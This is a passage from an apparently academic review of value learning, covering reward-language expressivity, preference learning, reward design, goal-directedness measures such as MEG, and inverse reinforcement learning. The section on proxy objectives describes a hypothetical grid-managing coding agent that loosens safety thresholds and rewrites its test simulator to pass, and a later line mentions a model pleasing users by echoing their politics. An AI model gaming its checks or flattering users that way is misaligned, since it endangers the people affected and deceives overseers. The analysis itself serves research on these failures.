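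The algebra suits the marathon runner quite well if the final state records injuries, because "avoid injury" remains a separate goal when the runner gives up on the marathon. But real runners can't predict their injuries. The algebra suits the rat less well, because its three cheeses are in different places and no single place counts as reaching them all. "And" therefore gives a reward of 0 everywhere unless the state also records which cheeses the rat has eaten.

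### Comparing seventeen languages

Subramani and colleagues count one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of 17 languages. Listing a ranking of policies directly is at the top of the order because it can express any ranking, but nobody could write such a list for a realistic task. Markov rewards are below reward machines, which can express any Markov reward by leaving their memory unused.

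Some languages that look different are equally expressive. For example, applying a function to the return from a single Markov reward can express any way of scoring whole trajectories. The designer chooses rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return, and the function then maps each return to the desired score for its trajectory. Similarly, a function of several expected returns can express any scoring of policies based on how likely they make each trajectory, but this may take one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For a grid with 25 squares and four actions, that is 2,500 rewards. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that such constructions may have little practical significance.

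In many other cases, such as LTL and reward machines, each of two languages can express something the other can't. Suppose the robot is standing outside C and enters it with probability ε at each step. If ε is above zero, however small, the robot is certain to enter eventually, so the probability of satisfying "never enter C" is 0. If ε is exactly zero, the probability is 1. A reward machine with discounting can't rank policies this way, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for entering C, a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering at each step lowers the expected return by about 0.01.

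But when a robot's moves have predictable results, LTL can't rank three fixed routes without ties. Each route makes the formula either true or false, so at least two of them must tie. A reward for shorter journeys can rank all three. Somebody who asks a robot never to enter a room probably wants both a strict rule and a ranking of the risks of breaking it, since they would prefer a one-in-a-million chance to a one-in-ten chance even if neither is acceptable.

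Three other languages have their own strengths and weaknesses:

- Limit-average reward ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run. It ignores anything that happens only near the start, so a robot that wrecks the kitchen on its first day and behaves well afterwards does as well as one that never wrecks it.
- Regularised reinforcement learning also scores the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. This suits a goalkeeper who wants to be unpredictable.
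- Applying a function to a policy's expected return can express the traveller's wish for at least a 95% chance of catching a flight.

These three languages, LTL and reward machines can each express a task that none of the other four can. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claim about expressivity, but only argue that the most expressive languages would be hard to optimise. They also consider only policies that depend only on the current state. The delivery robot has to turn one way at J before visiting A and the other way afterwards, so no such policy works unless the state records the robot's progress. Many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies with memory.

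### Learning several objectives from preferences

Most systems that learn an objective from people estimate one number for each step or each answer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers option 1 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's answers as likely as possible. If half the answers come from someone who prefers a fast robot and half from someone who prefers a slow one, the best-fitting rewards for fast and slow are equal, so the program learns neither preference.

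Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *LEMUR* by learning a separate reward for each teacher. They then train a set of policies that weigh the teachers differently, and each person can pick the one they like best. They tested it on four simulated tasks, mostly with two scripted teachers who disagreed. In a lunar landing task, for example, one teacher wanted precise landings and the other wanted to save fuel. Agents trained on pooled answers, or on the average of the separately learned rewards, made no progress on any of the four tasks. LEMUR came closest to an agent that knew the teachers' true rewards.

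Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. Adikari and colleagues scored each method by its best policy for each teacher, and LEMUR had several policies while the averaging methods had one. The comparison with PbMORL, an earlier method that learned from pooled answers, is fairer because PbMORL used the same number of policies as LEMUR. On a standard measure of how good and varied the policies are, LEMUR was clearly better on a hopping task and within one standard deviation of PbMORL on the other three tasks. The main version of LEMUR also relies on knowing how each teacher weighs the underlying components, which real people could rarely specify, but a version without this information still found good compromises. In the only test with human teachers, two people from the research team answered 200 questions each. One set of preferences produced long, bounding strides and the other produced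 a low crouch.

One person can also have several objectives. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own objectives. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt might use the robot's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. It is hard to say which attempt is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic. Annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts at this task and made more than 1,477 judgements, using 41 labels.

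A single model takes a video and a label, such as "speed", and returns a score for the whole sequence of observations, not only the latest step. The robot's policy then learns what behaviour goes with each combination of scores, and a user can ask for high scores on the labels they care about. Across four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task, this approach did 38 percentage points better than the next-best method.

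Torne and colleagues compared their method in simulation with one based on overall preferences, giving both the same number of judgements. On a task about rearranging objects, their method succeeded 84% of the time and the other 79%. The gap was much larger when the robot had to place a nut on a peg. The training data included fast and slow attempts at the left peg but only slow ones at the right. When asked to be fast and use the right peg, the robot did so faster than in any example it had seen. People's goals can be recombined in this way too, although this task combined only two simple parts. Somebody still has to choose a target score for each label, so the method postpones the trade-off between labels instead of removing it.

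### Learning from "I can't compare them"

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program could learn if people were allowed to say they can't rank two options. Preference learning usually discards such answers. In their model, a person has a utility for each of several objectives and can judge one option better than, worse than, as good as, or incomparable to another. The person is more likely to judge two options incomparable the more the objectives conflict.

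Suppose there are two objectives, speed and safety, and let δ be the list of differences between two options. With simple settings for the model's other parameters, the four answers have these scores:

- better: half the sum of δ
- worse: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: 1
- incomparable: √2 × the standard deviation of δ

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the first option is better by 3 on both objectives, "better" has a probability of about 84%. If it is 3 better on speed and 3 worse on safety, "incomparable" has a probability of about 94%. An inability to choose therefore counts as evidence of a conflict, which fits the emigrant who can't rank freedom against security but would be misleading if the person hadn't understood the question.

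This extra information makes learning harder. An "incomparable" label means that each option is better in some respect, but it doesn't indicate which one is faster and which is safer. Two opposite explanations fit equally well, and a blend of them fits badly, so training can settle on a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that every model meeting their basic requirements has a version of this problem.

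Even with unlimited answers, the program can't fully recover the objectives. If there are two, it can learn them except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same answers, and only their sum is certain. The program might learn three blends of speed, safety and comfort without being able to tell which is which. If the user later stopped caring about comfort, there would be no separate comfort objective to delete. Asking about each objective by name, as Torne and colleagues do, avoids the problem but takes more questions. Drago and colleagues' results are mainly theoretical and assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

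### Fitting weights to designed features

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a method for people with no training in reinforcement learning. They first ask why each stated objective matters. A driver who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks, for example, probably wants to save time, which a program can measure in seconds. They then use a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant measurements. If a set of causes fully determines an outcome, measuring the causes is enough. An algorithm finds the least demanding set of measurements that covers all the objectives.

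The reward is a weighted sum of these measurements, and the method finds the weights by asking about invented examples, such as whether the driver would prefer a trip that takes ten minutes less but costs $3 more. With two measurements, only the ratio of the weights matters, so the method has to find a single angle between 0° and 90°. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining range, so after ten questions the range is less than a tenth of a degree wide. For n measurements, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n times the logarithm of the precision required.

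The method is efficient because it treats every answer as exactly right. One careless answer to the first question could permanently rule out the true weights, and no later question would reveal the mistake. Somebody with a preferential gap might be unable to answer. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would matter. The method also can't capture the goals that Skalse and Abate showed no weighted sum can express.

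The choice of measurements may matter more than the weights. In Shi and Knox's example, peak acceleration stands in for collisions, but a car could keep its acceleration low and still roll gently into a cyclist. They suggest using several measurements, so that an agent can't score well on all of them without doing roughly what the designer wanted. Whether that is enough depends on how capable the agent is.

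### What an error in the objective costs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will turn almost any error into a catastrophe. Its example is a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

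In their model, a designer has a true reward for each possible outcome but can give the agent only a proxy. The designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy's expected value.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the results of two agents. The first is a humanoid robot with random, untrained controls, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward, and so does everything in its power to achieve some arbitrary arrangement of the world. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

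The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let p be the share of outcomes that are safe, q the share that turn out to be attainable, and v the required probability of a safe result. Then

bits needed ≥ (1/q) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

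The term in square brackets is roughly the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to supply that much for many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the designer needs a contingency plan with about a million safe outcomes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, describing one outcome could take terabytes, and the plan could need millions or billions of such descriptions.

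The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the agent must be safe half the time, the formula gives about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to specify by hand but not much for a modern training dataset. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

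A more important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer anything about one from learning about another. Human goals aren't like this, since somebody who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups and gives every outcome in a group the same reward. The designer then needs a plan that covers groups rather than individual outcomes. They argue that this helps little, because a group might be as hard to attain as any single outcome in it. But that holds only if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same environments. A broad group like "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains so many outcomes that some of them will be attainable almost anywhere, and the bound then becomes small.

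A richer language doesn't avoid the theorem just by being more expressive, because an outcome in the model can be a complete history of observations, and the proxy can be any function of that history, including a temporal logic formula or a scoring program. Even "never enter C", which sounds like a rule about conduct, counts as an objective about outcomes if the agent's observations record where it has been. But a richer language can describe regularities briefly. The line about C in the delivery program rules out every journey through C. This helps with dangers that a designer can describe in advance. Marklund and colleagues think there are too many dangers to list, although a designer can fix each one after noticing it.

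The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge the agent's actions directly. An agent trained to imitate people has such an objective, but it can't cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can make an imperfect proxy useful. Under mild conditions, some proxy, optimised to some degree, does better than an uninformed policy, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right degree of optimisation.

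Their other suggestion is to keep updating the objective while the agent works. A designer who can answer questions about the options actually available doesn't have to plan for all the others. Torne and colleagues did this on a small scale. As their robot learned to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all, then moved on to wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold reliably. Badly folded shorts are easy to fix, but the agent running the power grid could cause a blackout before anyone thought to ask about the thresholds.

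## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

We can define a goal precisely without knowing whether a particular person, animal or program is pursuing it. A value learner has to determine whether they are, because it shouldn't treat a reflex or an accident as evidence of what somebody wants. Most attempts to measure goal-directedness start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

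Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing works. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and expects it to act on its beliefs to get what it desires. Dennett thinks people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

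In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two stances on a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Physics explains a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a neural network that works by simple reaction. A physical description of the network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter and predicts its moves quite well.

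The intentional stance uses a weaker sense of "goal" than the rat experiments do. It requires only that we can predict what a rat does by assuming it wants food, whereas the devaluation test checks whether the rat represents the food it is working for.

### Every behaviour maximises something

A wind-up toy walks forward until it hits a wall and falls over. It perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 point for every moment in which the toy does what its clockwork makes it do, and 0 otherwise. Every system has a function like this, so we learn nothing about a system from knowing that it maximises *some* utility function.

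Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses this point against the popular argument, based on money pumps and similar "coherence arguments", that any sufficiently intelligent machine will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

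According to the same comment, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence at least creates pressure towards such behaviour. There may well be such pressure, since people usually train AI systems to bring about particular outcomes. But that is a fact about how people build AI systems, and it doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility.

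A measure of goal-directedness has to exclude the toy's utility function. It could penalise complicated functions, test whether the behaviour changes when the environment does, or restrict what the function may refer to.

### Agents, devices and mice on ice

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A "device" has a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front and the last move was up, go left". An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, then

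P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles, the device explanation fit its moves far better. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The result depends on which explanations the observer considers, as the researchers intended. For example, a triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but the four possible goals didn't include avoiding walls.

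In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be ideal for blocking the water, but it isn't trying to, and it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left only 30%. An experimenter can then put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it had been going right to get the cheese.

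By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, the process that trains a reinforcement learning program is an agent, but the trained program usually isn't, because it has stopped learning. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out the design process and examines whether a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about its surroundings.

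Changing the effects of actions can also help to identify a goal. *Agency from a causal perspective* describes a language model that adapts its answers to each user's politics. The model might be aiming either to please users or to get more reward. To find out which, a researcher could reward the model for disagreeing with users and give it time to adapt.

### Penalising complicated goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, excludes the toy's utility function by penalising complexity. Kosoy's measure looks for the goal and beliefs that make the following difference as large as possible:

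g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(goal) − C(beliefs)

Here C measures complexity by counting a program's length and the time and memory it needs, and "does at least as well" means achieving the goal to at least the same degree, given those beliefs. The toy scores about zero because a list of its movements is about as complicated as the toy. A strong chess program scores high because the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate fit on a page or two, while playing well takes either a lot of code or a lot of computing. C has to include computing time because a very short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, if it had practically unlimited time.

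*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains that Kosoy wants such a theory because it would help with value learning, by treating humans as agents, and with detecting agents that nobody meant to create. Kosoy thinks behaviour alone is enough to attribute utility functions, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued is essentially impossible. The measure gives a principled reason to reject the toy's utility function, but it would be very hard to calculate for a real system, because that requires finding the simplest of all the policies that do equally well.

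### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, infers which goal the system is pursuing. A laptop can calculate MEG in small environments.

Their main example is another mouse. It starts in the middle of a row, sees a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves left or right. A researcher first draws a causal model with three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher then supposes that the movement is a decision and that getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

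A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so this utility function alone doesn't predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that achieves that level on average.

Among policies that achieve the goal equally well, the measure uses the most random one because it makes the fewest extra assumptions. Suppose two equally short paths lead to the cheese. A mouse that always takes the northern path gets the cheese as often as one that picks a path at random. But if we assume only that the mouse wants cheese, we have no reason to expect one path over the other, so the model assigns each a probability of one half.

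When there is only one decision to make, these policies all have the same form:

m_β(action) = e^(β × U(action)) / (sum of e^(β × U) over all the actions)

U(action) is the expected utility of an action, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A negative β favours the worst actions. MEG is the score of whichever β predicts the system best, compared with random guessing:

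MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log m_β(chosen action) − log(1/n)]

n is the number of available actions, the logarithms are natural, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

1. The model goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. It predicts best when this probability is 0.8, which requires e^2β = 4 and therefore β = log 2, or about 0.69.
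3. Its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69.
5. MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, because an infinite β predicts it perfectly and scores 0, compared with −0.69 for a random prediction. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time has a MEG of 0. The 80% mouse gets only 28% of the perfect mouse's score because MEG measures evidence. Each choice by the perfect mouse doubles the odds of the goal hypothesis relative to random movement, so seven choices give odds of more than 100 to 1. The 80% mouse has to make about 24 choices to give similar odds.

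A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that anyone who wants to distinguish the two mice can give a negative score to a system that does worse than random.

### Calculating MEG

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, calculating a value Q for each action:

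Q(action now) = expected value of [reward + (1/β) × log(sum of e^(β × Q) over the next actions)]

When β is positive, the logarithmic term is a smoothed version of the highest value available at the next step, and it approaches that maximum as β grows. These values then replace U in the formula for the model's policy.

To find the best β, the algorithm compares the expected utility of the real system with that of the model:

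new β = old β + step size × (system's utility − model's utility)

For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the system's utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the algorithm starts at β = 0, the model's utility is 0, so a step size of 1 raises β to 0.6. The model now predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese 77% of the time, which gives a utility of 0.54, so the next step raises β to 0.66. Further steps bring β closer to log 2. The prediction score has only one peak as β changes, so the algorithm can't converge to the wrong peak.

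The researcher often doesn't know which utility function to test. For example, they may suspect that a recommendation system is influencing its users' preferences without knowing in what way. They can choose some target variables, and MEG becomes the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. MacDermott and colleagues represent the function with a small neural network and adjust it together with β. This search can stop before it reaches the highest score, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

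### What the definition guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove four results about MEG. One is that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, doesn't change the score. A standard IRL model used directly lacks this property because it in effect fixes β at 1. With utilities of +1 and −1, its prediction score for a perfect mouse is −0.13. With +2 and −2, the score is −0.018, which is closer to the maximum of 0, so the mouse looks more goal-directed only because the researcher chose bigger numbers. In MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and doesn't change the score.

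MEG is also never negative and can't exceed the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is about 13.9 for ten decisions with four options each, compared with 0.69 for the mouse's single choice, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable.

A system that can't influence a utility function has a MEG of zero with respect to it. Suppose a mouse always runs left before it rains. Its movements predict the weather well, but every policy leads to the same amount of rain. The most random policy that achieves this amount is to run left or right with equal probability, which predicts the mouse's movements no better than chance.

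The most interesting result for value learning is about what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. If a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, and nothing else links its decisions to that outcome, then it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the outcome.

For example, suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination only to avoid flu, which has a utility of −1, and the vaccination reduces her chance of flu from 10% to 4%. A researcher can write a second utility function that assigns −0.04 to being vaccinated and −0.10 to not being vaccinated. This function doesn't depend on flu, but it gives every policy the same expected utility as the original, so it makes the same predictions. Some other function of vaccination may predict even better, which is why the theorem includes the words "at least".

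MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers don't have to look far into the future. A system pursuing an outcome next week will also appear to be pursuing something tomorrow. But a value learner can't use MEG to determine which of the two somebody wants for its own sake, at least until one becomes possible without the other, as with the pill that would let Miriam skip the injection.

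### Testing MEG beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square 30% of the time. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff, and −1 on every other square.

The first experiment made a good policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With respect to the environment's own reward, MEG was 2.4 when 10% of moves were random, 0.2 at 50%, and close to zero from 60% onwards. When the search could choose any utility function over squares, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

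Both scores fall as they should, but 2.4 is remarkably low for a policy that makes the best move nine times out of ten. This is probably because the policy's mistakes are random, so they can be harmless or disastrous, while a model with a high β makes disastrous mistakes much less likely than harmless ones. To match the policy's average reward, the model needs a low β, and it then predicts even the good moves badly. A low score may therefore mean that a system's mistakes differ from those the model predicts, even if the system is pursuing exactly the goal in question.

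The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by adding more goal squares.

| Goal squares | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for any utility function over squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally scores lower because more policies achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. Suppose a mouse faces four doors and always chooses the first. If the cheese is behind that door only, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its choice exactly, and MEG is log 4, or about 1.39. If there is cheese behind three of the doors, including the first, the most random policy that always finds cheese chooses each of the three a third of the time, and MEG drops to log 4 − log 3, or about 0.29. If there is cheese behind every door, MEG is zero.

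The last column of the table stays roughly constant because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when there are others. A narrower utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behaviour better than the true reward does. With a single goal square, the search scored lower than the true reward. It should have been able to match that score, so it must not have found the best function.

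### What a researcher has to choose

MEG excludes the wind-up toy's utility function only if the researcher leaves the toy's actions out of the target variables. If the function can refer to actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

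Leaving out too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose an experimenter names one of two pictures at random, and a participant always picks the one named. If the only target variable is the participant's choice, no utility function predicts it better than chance, and MEG is zero. If the target also includes the instruction, MEG is 0.69 for each choice. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher measured the wrong variables, and MacDermott and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none. Dividing a variable into finer or coarser categories can also change the score.

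MEG also inherits the limits of utility functions. The machine described earlier tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets all the sweets. The utility function that best predicts this gives a high value to either child getting everything and a low value to the machine's other two options. MEG is then 0.69 out of a possible 1.39, which is clear evidence of a goal. But that utility function describes the goal as one child getting everything, whereas the machine's actual goal concerns the worse-off child.

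Researchers can't calculate MEG from recordings of behaviour alone, because they also need to know how other policies would perform in the same environment. They can run thousands of policies in a grid, but not in somebody's career. The calculation may also be intractable in environments with many variables, and MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on small grids.

Finally, MEG covers only the situations that a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. If the cheese always comes on a yellow plate, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow plates get the same score for both goals. Kenton and colleagues' method could distinguish them by moving the cheese to a blue plate, but it gives only a yes or no answer. It also requires the researcher to label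 some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how the others behave. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same mouse counts as an agent with these labels but not without them. They suggest calculating MEG after interventions to combine the advantages of both methods, but leave this for future work.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their objections are about special cases, such as a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

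The definition implies the opposite, because if no policy can get the cheese, MEG is zero for all of them, by the same theorem that covers the mouse and the rain. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't count against MEG, because a score of zero means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards the cheese.

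A hungry mouse might search an empty grid for an hour and still have zero MEG for getting cheese, because MEG is calculated from the mouse's real chances, not its beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's wish not to have a scorpion in the bedroom would likewise score zero for anyone who lives where there are no scorpions. To detect goals like these, a researcher would have to include situations in which the mouse can find cheese or the person can meet a scorpion.

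In another case, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result might depend on how the researcher draws the causal model, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But MEG depends on the expected utility of each policy, so if all policies have the same expected utility, MEG is zero however many intermediate states the model has. MEG could be above zero for a different goal, with a utility function that refers to the mouse's route.

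Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. MEG can distinguish some of these goals. If cheddar and brie are both available and the mouse always goes to the cheddar, a utility function that rewards only cheddar will score higher than one that rewards any cheese. If the mouse only ever finds cheddar, the two functions will tie, and no other measure of the same behaviour could distinguish them either.

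But MEG also favours narrow goals when a broad one is correct. Suppose somebody lives near four equally good bakeries and always goes to the same one out of habit. Like the mouse with the four doors, they'll seem to want bread from that bakery much more than bread in general. If the bakery closed, a machine that had learned the narrower goal would have no reason to suggest another. Kosoy's penalty for complexity would help only if the broader goal were simpler to describe.

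Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG can't handle several agents. They imagine two mice that want the same cheese and each take the other's decision into account. The arrows in the causal model then form a loop, which the definition doesn't allow. Game theory has methods for such loops, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

This exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. If the mice move at the same time, each can react only to the other's earlier moves, so drawing a separate variable for each moment removes the loop. A researcher can also measure how goal-directed one mouse is by holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. However, the score then applies only against that policy, and if the other mouse learns to bluff, the researcher has to measure again. The same problem arises with people, whose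 goals constantly change in response to what others do.

The most general objection is that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their definition relative. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett, who treats attributing a goal to a system as a useful way to predict it. But a measurement can depend on an observer's choices without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the reference point, and two people who agree on that point will get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the possible utility functions should get the same MEG.

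Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents. A simulation would provide more varied situations than a single grid, but somebody would still have to choose which features of the behaviour to record. That choice is especially difficult in value learning. If the recorded features leave out what a person cares about, that person can get the same low score as somebody who acts at random, and researchers can't tell from the score which feature is missing.

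## Inferring goals from what people do

A measure like MEG scores how well some goal explains a person's behaviour. To identify that goal, researchers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

### How IRL works

Suppose a commuter takes the train on 88 mornings out of 100 and the bus on the other 12. An IRL program handles this in four steps:

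1. It describes the commuter's situation as an MDP with the rewards left blank.
2. It adopts a model of how people act on their rewards.
3. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how likely the model makes the 100 observed choices.
4. It keeps the reward function that makes them most likely.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common models for the second step. The simplest assumes that people always act optimally. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, people follow the rule that MEG uses for a single decision:

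P(action) ∝ e^(β × Q(action))

Q is the person's expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. With β = 1, the train's inferred Q is higher than the bus's by log(88/12), or about 2. MEG adapts the third model, maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people maximise a mixture of reward and randomness.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which people always choose the best option but know things the observer doesn't, such as that a friend is on the bus today. If these hidden considerations follow a particular probability distribution, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann rationality. The two interpretations fit the data equally well, but they have different implications for what a value learner should do. A helpful program would prevent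 the 12 bus rides if they were mistakes, but it shouldn't interfere if the commuter had good reasons for them.

IRL can work well when the range of possible goals is narrow. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But in route planning the traveller's destination is already known, so IRL only has to infer which routes they prefer.

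### Many rewards for one behaviour

If a program assumes that people act optimally, a reward that is the same for every action explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that an IRL program may return this reward unless its designers prevent it.

Other ambiguities are harmless because they don't change the ranking of policies. A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, shape with potentials, or move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, £5 for tossing a coin has the same average as £10 for heads and nothing for tails. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into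 the other.

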